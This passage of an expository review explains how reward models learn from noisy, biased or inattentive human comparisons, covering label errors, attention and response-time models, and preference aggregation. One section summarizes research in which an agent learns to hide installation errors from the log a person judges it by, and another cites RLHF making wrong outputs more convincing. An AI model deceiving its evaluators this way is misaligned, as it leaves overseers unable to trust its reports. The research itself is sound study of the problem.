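where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n people are right.

Now suppose the camera filming the runs makes close passes look wider than they are, and this misleads everyone on one question in five. On the remaining questions, each person is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. A single answer is still right 70% of the time overall.

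| People asked | Majority is right if all mistakes are independent | Majority is right if the camera misleads everyone on one question in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

With three people, a team could hardly tell whether the people's mistakes were independent or caused by the misleading camera. The agreement rate would not help. Two people agree 58% of the time if their mistakes are independent and 83% of the time with the misleading camera, so the group with the permanent error looks more reliable. The same caution applies to AI judges, which agreed with each other more than 90% of the time in *TaP*.

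A majority can also be less reliable than an individual. If each person is right only 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority vote of nine people is right 27% of the time.

Questions with known answers can be used to measure how much majority voting improves accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by an AI model. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. If people's mistakes had been independent, a majority of just five would have been right about 90% of the time. People may have shared a bias, or some sentences may have been hard for everyone, but in either case extra votes add less accuracy than they would if mistakes were independent.

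*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with more than 420 people. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9% across eight sets of questions, ranging from long-document reading to spotting deception. On one of the deception sets, majority answers were right 73.3% of the time, the same as individual answers.

When people share a bias, the reward model learns it as if it were part of what they want. Suppose that the length L of a response sways people's choices in addition to its true value R:

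log odds of preferring A to B = β[R(A) − R(B)] + b[L(A) − L(B)]

A reward model based on the usual formula can fit these answers perfectly with the reward R + (b/β)L. If β is 1 and each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the log odds, then 62% of the time people will choose a response that is 200 words longer over one whose true reward is 0.5 higher.

If a team suspects that length is biasing people's comparisons, it can fit the effect of length as a separate term and leave that term out of the reward. *WorldPM* controls for length and formatting when it evaluates its reward models. This correction may also remove whatever people had good reason to like about longer responses, and it does nothing about a bias that nobody has thought of.

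### What wrong labels do to a reward model

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports estimated error rates of about 15% to 42% in public preference datasets. If a fraction ε of answers are reversed at random, an option that people would have chosen with probability p wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. As long as ε is below one half, the better option still wins more often, so the agent could identify it from unlimited answers. But errors increase the number of answers the agent needs. For a close pair, it needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

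Reward models withstand a fair amount of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%. When all the labels were random, it scored 53.2%, close to chance. A random label still favors the better response about half the time, so replacing 25% of the labels is a milder test than reversing 25% of them.

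Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in the helpful-and-harmless dataset and trained reward models of 86 million and two billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels changed which response the smaller model preferred in 11% of pairs, but lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points because some of these changes turned wrong verdicts into right ones. The average gap in reward between preferred and rejected responses halved with 16% of labels wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A smaller gap leaves less room for further error, though it doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking.

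Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu reversed 30% of them, either on the pairs with the clearest winners or on the closest pairs. Errors on the clear pairs changed the smaller model's preference in 23% of cases, and errors on the close pairs changed it in 40%. This is a problem because people make more mistakes on close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that assume a uniform error rate, since people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

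To see what an agent would do with such rewards, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The improvement over a random pick shrank as label errors increased, and it vanished at 50%. But the reward model trained with 50% errors still gave its picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so a team that watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. The scores depended on response length, although the labels used to train that model contained no information about what people preferred.

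Errors in people's answers can do more harm to policies trained with reinforcement learning. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) raised the error rate in the comparisons from 0% to 20% and found that some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets. The paper's own method learns what the preferred trajectories have in common instead of fitting each comparison. Its performance stayed stable, though other methods sometimes did better when there were few errors.

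*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on people's approval can also make wrong outputs more convincing to evaluators. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* has since found that the pressure towards agreement in preference data varies by dataset and subject.

### Truer answers, or only more uniform ones?

To find out whether a remedy makes answers more accurate, researchers need something to check the answers against, such as a fact or a reward that they assigned to the participants. Otherwise, they can only measure whether people's answers have become more alike.

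Attention checks help. Broukhim and colleagues paired a sensible response with a nonsensical one and excluded the 12 of their 106 recruits who preferred the nonsensical one. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who pass such checks can still be inconsistent. When they excluded the most inconsistent people from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent half had rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half.

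Nobody knows which of those verdicts were right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may select severe raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so recruiters cannot simply use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters.

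A team can also filter the labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* reports better language models after training the reward model on labels that appeared robust. This is closer to evidence that those labels were correct, since it measures the resulting models. However, such a filter could discard unusual answers that were correct.

Labeling each pair several times averages out random mistakes, but fewer pairs can be labeled with the same number of answers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites older studies in which estimating each annotator's reliability worked better than a simple majority vote. However, if reliability is estimated from how often a person agrees with the others, the one person who notices that the camera view is misleading will get the least weight.

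Clearer instructions reliably increase agreement between people. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), researchers revised their instructions over several pilot rounds, and the share of unanimous verdicts on whether a response was correct rose from 61% to 75%. This process can be expensive. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the developer discards much of the first batches while deciding what it wants. Agreement can rise because better instructions resolve a real ambiguity or because they replace people's own judgement with the developer's.

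### Training people to fit the formula

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* can distinguish accurate answers from answers that merely agree with each other, because the researchers taught participants a reward function and then checked whether the algorithm recovered it from their answers. Participants compared paths on a grid. The researchers tried to make them judge by either total reward or segment regret, and compared them with a group they did not try to influence.

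| What the researchers did | Intended basis for judgement | People in the group | Did answers fit it better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity on screen | Total reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Showed the quantity on screen | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on the same task | Total reward | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Trained people on the same task | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
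| Trained people on a different task | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on a different task | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Total reward | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 | Slightly, not significantly | Yes |

When people's answers followed the formula more closely, the algorithm usually learned a more accurate reward, but not always. On the same task, people who learned to judge by total reward followed the formula more closely, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from them. The researchers attribute this to comparisons by total reward leaving part of the reward function unidentified.

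Training can also tire people. Those who learned to calculate regret and then moved to a new task reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned to add up rewards. The researchers suspect that fatigue kept the regret group's answers from moving towards the formula.

Rewording a question is easy, but the effects are hard to predict. In a version of the grid with random outcomes, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" should have made people judge by how much each path improved their prospects, luck included. Instead, the wording significantly moved them towards judging by regret.

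### Written reasons

People's reasons do not reliably confirm their choices, though asking for reasons might make people choose more carefully or reveal when they have chosen badly. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. People missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. The reasons they wrote for swapped choices were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write.

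One person had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. A fluent reason is therefore poor evidence that the label is right. The experiment is limited because people could not see the two responses side by side when they wrote their reasons, and some of those reasons still described the response they had originally chosen. It also does not test reasons that people write before choosing. Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria first, which may be more useful, but has not tried it.

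### AI help for evaluators

An AI assistant can help people find mistakes they would have missed, but it can also persuade them to repeat its own. Jain and colleagues had an AI model check facts and gave people only the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. People judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the model. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw search results and quotations the model had found.

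Showing people the model's verdict and confidence made them rely on the model too much. Showing them evidence alone made their answers more accurate, because it helped when the model was right and did not hurt when the model was wrong. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate.

Xu and colleagues gave people an AI model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions that were hard for the model. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong. Most of the gain therefore came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little from catching errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports difficulty in giving useful help to people who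 know that an AI system is usually, but not always, correct.

Xu and colleagues also had the model divide each question into smaller ones and pass on those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required searching for facts, but did not improve it on the three sets about deception. They suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI system in it was being deceptive.

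## Can the agent tell a close call from a difference people missed?

Suppose a hundred people compare two of the delivery robot's runs, and 55 prefer the slow one. The standard formula with β = 1 converts this split into a difference in return of 0.2, so the robot rates the runs as almost equally good. The runs may be that close, or the fast run may have clipped a wheelchair at the edge of the picture. If ten people noticed and all chose the slow run, while the other ninety missed it and split evenly, the result would also be 55 to 45.

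In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) separates comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. People tend to check what is easy to check, such as fluency, length and format, so they can easily miss a subtle error in a well-written answer. If their choices then split evenly, a reward model that treats every even split as a near-tie will learn that the error hardly matters.

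An even split can also mean that each option is better in a different respect. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) learn a separate reward for each objective and let people answer "incomparable" in such cases. That answer helps people who see a conflict between speed and safety, but someone who missed the wheelchair has no reason to choose it.

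### Attention as a multiplier

Up to now β has been one number for each person. Xing lets it change from question to question and adds a second term:

log odds of preferring A to B = η + β [R(A) − R(B)]

R is the value the person would give each option after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how strongly the difference in R between the options affects the answer. The default η represents tendencies unrelated to that difference, such as picking the option shown second.

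The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of choosing well against the effort of finding out more. If each unit of information takes effort κ, the best balance gives log odds of this form with β = 1/κ, so a difference that takes a lot of effort to check has a low β. The theory yields this exact formula only under certain conditions, and Xing presents the general version as a model motivated by the theory.

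With η at zero, the 55–45 split means a difference of 0.2 if β is 1, but a difference of 4 if β is 0.05. This is a problem when β varies between questions because people can judge some pairs much more easily than others. If β were 0.05 for every question, it would do little harm, because it would only rescale the rewards.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. They could be three runs of the delivery robot. Suppose one camera filmed B and C from the same side, which makes them easy to compare, while another filmed A from behind. The log odds in favour of the better run are ε for A against either B or C, and 5ε for B against C, where ε is small. The table uses ε = 0.4.

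| Pair | True difference | β | People who choose the better run | What the fitted reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

In every pair, most people choose the better run, so counting majorities would rank the runs correctly. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same answers, with equal numbers for each pair and C's reward fixed at zero, wrongly ranks B first. It gives A a reward of about 8/3 ε and B a reward of about 10/3 ε. The fit approaches these values as the number of answers grows, so collecting more answers would not correct the ranking.

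This happens because differences in reward have to add up. If A leads B by ε and B leads C by 5ε, A should lead C by 6ε, but in people's answers it leads by only ε. No set of rewards can reproduce all three leads, so the fit spreads the 5ε discrepancy equally over the three pairs, adding 5/3 ε to A's lead over C and subtracting 5/3 ε from each of the other two leads. B still leads C, but A's lead over B was only ε, so it becomes a deficit of 2/3 ε.

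The result also depends on how often the team asks about each pair. For small ε, the fit would rank A first if people compared A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, because the fit changes a lead less when more answers support it. So two teams could ask equally attentive people about the same three runs and train their robots to prefer different runs.

### The cycle test

A team can check for this kind of inconsistency. Start at any option, move from one compared pair to the next until you return to the start, and add up the log odds along the way, changing the sign whenever you cross a pair in the opposite direction. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives

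ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε.

Xing proves that some set of rewards reproduces the log odds exactly if and only if this sum is zero around every loop. Data can fail this test even when the majorities don't form a cycle. The data here fail it, although the majorities all fit the order A, B, C.

Passing the test is weak reassurance. Data pass if people are equally inattentive in every comparison. They also pass if a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, adds a fixed bonus to each option. The reward model then learns that bonus too. The test also needs at least three options that people have compared in a loop, and most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' data have only two.

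### What more answers cannot settle

If the sum around a loop is not zero, something other than a single reward is affecting the answers, but the answers do not show what it is. Xing's proof takes one line. Choose any values v for the options and any attention β for each pair, then set each default to

η = observed log odds − β [v(A) − v(B)].

These choices reproduce the data perfectly. The robot's 55–45 split, with log odds of 0.2, is what we would expect if the slow run is better by 4, β is 0.05 and there is no default. We would expect the same split if the fast run is better by 4, β is again 0.05, and a default of 0.4 favours the slow run. Neither a larger neural network nor more answers of the same kind would resolve this ambiguity.

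The proof allows every pair to have its own default of any size, but real biases are probably more constrained. A team can also constrain them, for instance by randomising the order of the options. If it could rule out defaults altogether, the majorities would show which option in each pair is better. The sizes of the differences would still be unknown, because any values that rank the three runs A, B, C would fit the answers with a suitable β for each pair.

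Low attention is expensive even when the agent knows β and there is no default. Suppose one run is better than another by δ, and the agent wants to know which. When βδ is small, people choose the better run with a probability of about 1/2 + βδ/4. After n answers, the better run is expected to have nβδ/4 more votes than half, while chance moves its total by about √n/2. The lead exceeds the chance variation only when n is above about 4/(β²δ²). Xing proves a matching limit for any method of analysing the answers:

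n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²),

where α is the permitted probability of picking the wrong run. For a difference of 2 and an error rate of 5%, the agent needs more than 80 answers if β is 0.1, and more than 8,000 if β is 0.01.

A related bound shows that choosing questions adaptively cannot solve the problem unless it finds questions that people can judge better. Near an even split, an answer given with β = 0.1 carries about a hundredth of the information it would carry with β = 1, although both look equally unpredictable. An agent that chooses questions by information gain and assumes β = 1 for all of them may therefore ask mostly about pairs that people cannot judge.

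### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for inconsistent loops in public data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two language models. The data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

Even the best set of scores for the models left 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained. Chance alone produces some inconsistency, so Xing fitted the best scores, used them to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and measured the unexplained share in each simulation. The average was 2.5%, and 95% of the simulations were below 3.5%. The probability of a simulated share of at least 4.2% was 0.008, which is good evidence that no single score per model generated the real votes.

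But the misfit is small. Describing the votes with the best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 bits that Xing's theory predicts from the size of the cycles. Part of this loss is due to chance, and a rough correction leaves 0.0013 bits. That is equivalent to misjudging a model's win rate in an even contest by about two percentage points. Nobody knows the models' true values, so the test cannot show whether the scores rank any of them wrongly.

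The finding also depends on how ties are counted. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, the evidence weakens to p = 0.06, and it disappears if pairs with few votes are also included. Xing also cautions that the votes combine many people and many prompts. One model may be better at poems and another at code, and mixing the two kinds of prompt can create cycles even if every voter is fully attentive. The test therefore rejects a single score but does not show that inattention is the cause.

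### Judgements with a known answer

To observe attention more directly, Xing turned to an experiment by Tavares and colleagues. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference in closeness because they set it, at up to three steps in either direction. They recorded each choice, how long it took and where the person looked.

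The estimated β was 1.14 for the whole group, but individual estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For a close pair, the least sensitive person would therefore have to answer about 36 times as often as the most sensitive one to provide the same information. Attention, eyesight and effort all affect these estimates, and the formula cannot separate their effects.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried more about the size, at 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. An extra second of looking was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing that bar, almost as much as a full step of real difference. Xing points out that people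 may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it, and that judging angles differs from having a preference.

### What response times can separate

Xing recommends recording response times because they contain information about the size of a difference that a choice leaves out. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, show how to use them. They assume a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence at a rate μ until the total reaches a threshold a in favour of one option. Then

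P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ)) and average time = a tanh(aμ) / μ.

The rate μ is the difference in reward between A and B, and a more cautious person has a higher threshold a. The decision time excludes the time the person needs to see or read the options. If a is 1, dividing the average choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) by the average decision time gives the difference in reward.

Response times help most when the difference between options is large. With a = 1, people choose the better option 98% of the time when the difference is 2 and 99.97% of the time when it is 4. Few datasets could distinguish those two rates, but the average response time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. Response times help much less near a tie, because the average is 1.00 for equal options and 0.99 for a difference of 0.2.

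Whether response times can reveal a difference people missed depends on why they missed it. The table gives three explanations for a run that 60% of people prefer, with figures calculated from the same formulas.

| Explanation | True difference | Difference people take in (μ) | Threshold (a) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The runs are nearly equal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| People answer in a hurry | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
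| People overlook most of a large difference | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.99 |

The agent can easily recognise haste, because hurried answers are much faster. But an overlooked difference produces exactly the same choices and response times as a near-tie, because in this model choices and times depend on the evidence the person takes in. The bars do not contradict this, because the whole difference was visible. Response times might still help if a few people notice the problem at once and the others never do, because the agent could then look for a cluster of fast answers that all favour the same run.

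In practice, response times are also noisy, and they depend on how fast each person works and how long the options take to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one annotator, and uses only their order. It matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61–83% as much data, but the response times were simulated. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model cannot reliably adapt to a new kind of person from choices alone, but can if it also has response times and people follow the drift-diffusion model. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data. A team that records real annotation times should therefore check that the times predict something it already knows before using them to train a reward model.

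### When the difference was out of view

People cannot notice a difference, however closely they look, if the evidence for it was never shown to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who judge an agent from partial observations, such as a log of its work. The person forms a belief about what probably happened in each run and compares the expected returns under that belief. The usual training method does not account for this step, so even with unlimited answers it learns how good each run looks to the person instead of how good it is.

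In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can redirect error messages away from the log. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, the person has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the person underestimates the chance that the agent hid an error, the agent learns to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that this is one of two ways to go wrong. They assume that each state always produces the same observation. If the learned policy is best by the person's impressions but not in reality, and the truly best policy does not look best to the person, then the learned policy does at least one of the following:

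- It makes the person overestimate its results more than they would overestimate those of the best policy, and looks better as a result (deceptive inflation).
- It reduces how much the person underestimates its results, but at a cost to the results themselves (overjustification).

An agent that fills the log with detail nobody wants, because the person would otherwise assume that it had done nothing, is overjustifying.

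A better-designed agent could account for the person's limited view. Lang and colleagues prove that if the agent knows exactly what the person believes after each observation, unlimited answers determine the return of every run up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of all changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the person's belief, whatever the person has seen.

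Suppose a lobby camera shows the delivery robot arriving but not the corridor behind it, and the person watching thinks it equally likely that the robot kept clear of people or brushed past them. If keeping clear is worth 2 and brushing past is worth 0, an arrival looks worth 1. It would also look worth 1 if those values were reversed. Every comparison based on the lobby camera would be the same either way, so a robot that knew the person's beliefs perfectly could still conclude that people enjoy being brushed past.

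In other cases the ambiguity disappears. In the example with the overlong log, the answers and the person's beliefs determine all the returns up to a constant, because each return must be a sum of rewards for individual states. When there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the agent's account of the person's beliefs causes only a proportionately small error in the returns.

Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of their examples. The usual method never found the best policy. The method that allowed for the person's limited view found it in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck, because the answers were ambiguous there too. The problems were tiny, and the program supplied the exact beliefs. Real people do not hold beliefs about every state of a complex system, so the researchers suggest modelling only what people expect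 about the features that affect the reward. They also show that a reward can fit all the answers and still lead to worse behaviour than the usual method does.

Showing people more of what happened is often simpler. Lang and colleagues mention combining many quick judgements based on partial views with a few slower ones based on the full record. Even a few runs of the delivery robot with a camera in the corridor would reveal whether people mind close passes. Another proposal is to let people question the agent about what happened, but nobody yet has a reliable way to make an agent report everything it knows.

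### Learning preferences and biases together

An agent could also try to learn from behaviour what mistakes a person makes, instead of being told. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns that reward into actions and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions.

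Someone who always picks the delivery robot's slow run may prefer slow runs and choose accordingly. Or they may prefer fast runs but always choose the option they like least, or have no preference and pick the slow run out of habit. All three explanations fit every answer. Watching the person in more situations may not help, because each explanation can be extended to cover the new choices. Without further assumptions, whatever the agent does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour would make the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

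Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as a scientist normally would, favours the wrong accounts. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that already contains the person's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add "and the person has no preferences". A realistic account has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

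The paper proves the result about reversed rewards, given a reasonable programming language, but acknowledges that its arguments that realistic accounts are long are informal. It concludes that an agent needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it calls normative assumptions, and that these cannot come from observation alone. People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

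The methods described so far already make an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, and Xing's requirement that β is never negative serves the same purpose. Either assumption rules out a person who always picks what they like least. Neither covers which differences people overlook, so an agent needs further assumptions about attention to recognise them.

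### How accurate must the model of the person be?

Any such assumptions will be partly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much this matters when an agent learns from demonstrations. Their first theorem shows that, in tasks with continuous actions, even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can lead the agent to infer a reward far from the true one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

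But this imaginary person deviates from the model at exactly the actions the agent happened to record, which is unlikely in practice. Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that a person's choices respond smoothly to what they want. Roughly, once an option has become less attractive as the reward changes in one direction, it does not become attractive again as the reward changes further. Then

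expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

where c measures how sharply the person's behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

Simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping, or cared too much about immediate rewards, produced errors in line with this bound. The researchers also recorded ten people trying to land a spacecraft in a game. Many crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, because they did not allow properly for gravity. The agent had to work out from such flights where the landing pad was. Its estimate improved as its assumed model of the pilots moved from near-perfect piloting towards an imitation of these people.

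It seems particularly important for the agent to model the right kind of mistake. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming the standard model of random mistakes harmed the inferred reward much more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they do not see a better one further away, and the agent concludes that they value the two almost equally. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a driving task in which inferring a reward was not enough to reproduce the behavior of a driver with limited attention. As with the cycle test, the agent can at least treat a poor fit as a sign that it has the wrong model of the person.

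Hong and colleagues report encouraging results, but their work does not remove the ambiguities above. It assumes that a correct model of the person would lead to only one reward. It also measures the distance between the true and the learned reward, and a learned reward that is close to the true one can still rank two options in the wrong order. Nobody has shown that the same bound holds for comparisons in which people's attention varies.

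### Raising attention

More time or better information can change β, while response times and models of bias only help the agent interpret answers already given. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of β, so a replay that doubled both β and the time per answer would cut the answers needed for a close split to a quarter and the total time to half. Evidence helped people in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, at least at first.

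Asking again under better conditions can also reveal a difference people missed. Suppose one of two runs is better by 2 and people first judge the pair with β = 0.1, so 55% choose the better run. If a second camera angle raised β to 1, 88% would choose the better run, whereas two equally good runs would still split evenly. A few dozen answers would distinguish these cases. The agent could then tell which run is better, but not by how much, because it does not know how much the second angle raised β.

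The help has to treat both options alike, since an instruction that points at one feature may sway people as well as inform them. A split that stays even is weaker evidence than one that moves, because the second camera may not show the problem either, or people may lack the knowledge to recognise it.

A team can estimate β by mixing in questions for which it knows the true difference, as the experiment with the bars did. For example, it could insert a known fault into some of the robot's runs and count how often people choose the faultless one. Using that figure elsewhere assumes that people overlook natural faults about as often as planted ones of the same size, which is doubtful for faults nobody has thought of. Xing advises being especially suspicious of even splits on safety questions. The delivery robot should not treat a 55–45 vote as permission to choose the fast run until people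 have seen both runs properly.

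## What do comparisons reveal when people disagree?

Suppose 60% of the people in a building gain 1 from the delivery robot's fast run and nothing from its slow run. The other 40%, who are less steady on their feet, gain 10 from the slow run and nothing from the fast one. If nobody makes a mistake, the fast run wins 60% of the comparisons. But the slow run has the higher average value, at 0.4 × 10 = 4 compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the fast run.

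Most training pools everyone's answers and fits a single reward model to them. The robot then sees only the 60–40 split, which would be the same if the minority gained 1 from the slow run instead of 10. Even one person's error-free answers don't show how strong a preference is. Pooling also hides whether people who answered differently were making mistakes or wanted different things.

Random mistakes would change the result even if people's preferences stayed the same. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the majority picks the fast run only 73% of the time and the minority almost never picks it, so the slow run wins 56% of all comparisons. If people answer more carefully, with β above about 1.6, the fast run wins again.

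### Average value or majority rule?

The robot should not necessarily choose the slow run just because it has the higher average. An average treats a gain of 10 for one person as equal to gains of 1 for ten others, which assumes that how much different people care can be measured in the same unit. People can also shift the average in their favor by exaggerating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

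Majority rule needs no common unit, because it counts each person once. With two options, nobody can help their preferred option by answering falsely. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that extra support for an option breaks a tie in its favor and never hurts it.

A majority can impose a large loss on others for a small gain for itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and badly harms those who need the money.

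Other goals are possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the first option scores higher if people's values are multiplied together, which is one way to favour equality.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for averaging people's values. Comparisons never reveal a person's zero point. Suppose Ann values two options at 4 and 1, and Ben values them at 0 and 2. A rule that helps whoever is worst off picks the second option, where the lowest value is 1 instead of 0. If Ben's values were 10 and 12, he would give the same answers, but the rule would pick the first option. The average favours the first option in both cases. Shirali and colleagues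 prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average ranks the options the same way wherever people's zero points lie.

Their argument shows what comparisons can support but leaves the moral question open. It also uses the noise in people's answers to set the unit of value. If the reward model sets β to 1 for everyone, a person who answers twice as consistently counts as caring twice as much.

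### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single reward model fitted to pooled answers ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. With three or more options, this is neither majority rule nor a ranking by average value. The result applies when answers depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an answer but that the reward model does not receive, such as who answered or which instructions they had. The proof assumes unlimited answers, spread equally across pairs, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

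Suppose the robot adds a very slow run, which everyone likes less than the slow one. From best to worst, the majority ranks the runs fast, slow, very slow, while the minority ranks them slow, very slow, fast.

| Run | Wins against fast | Wins against slow | Wins against very slow | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Slow | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.5 |
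| Very slow | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The fast run beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but the slow run ranks first. Adding a third run, which is nobody's favourite, has reversed the order of the fast and slow runs, although nobody changed their mind about those two.

Halpern and colleagues prove that, at the best fit, an option that wins a larger share of comparisons than another must have the higher reward. The model's predicted share for each option must equal the actual share, or a small change to that option's reward would improve the fit. The predicted share also rises with the option's reward, so the two shares can match only if the rewards follow the same order as the actual shares.

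The Borda count happened to pick the run with the higher average value here, but it can also pick an option with a lower one. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. If nobody makes a mistake, the medium summary wins two thirds of its comparisons with each rival and comes first, although its average value is 1 and the other two average 1.33. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours widely acceptable options, which can be sensible compromises or merely bland.

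Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking matches average value if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every option. This condition is plausible when the hidden context is carelessness, but not when it is a division between two groups with opposed interests.

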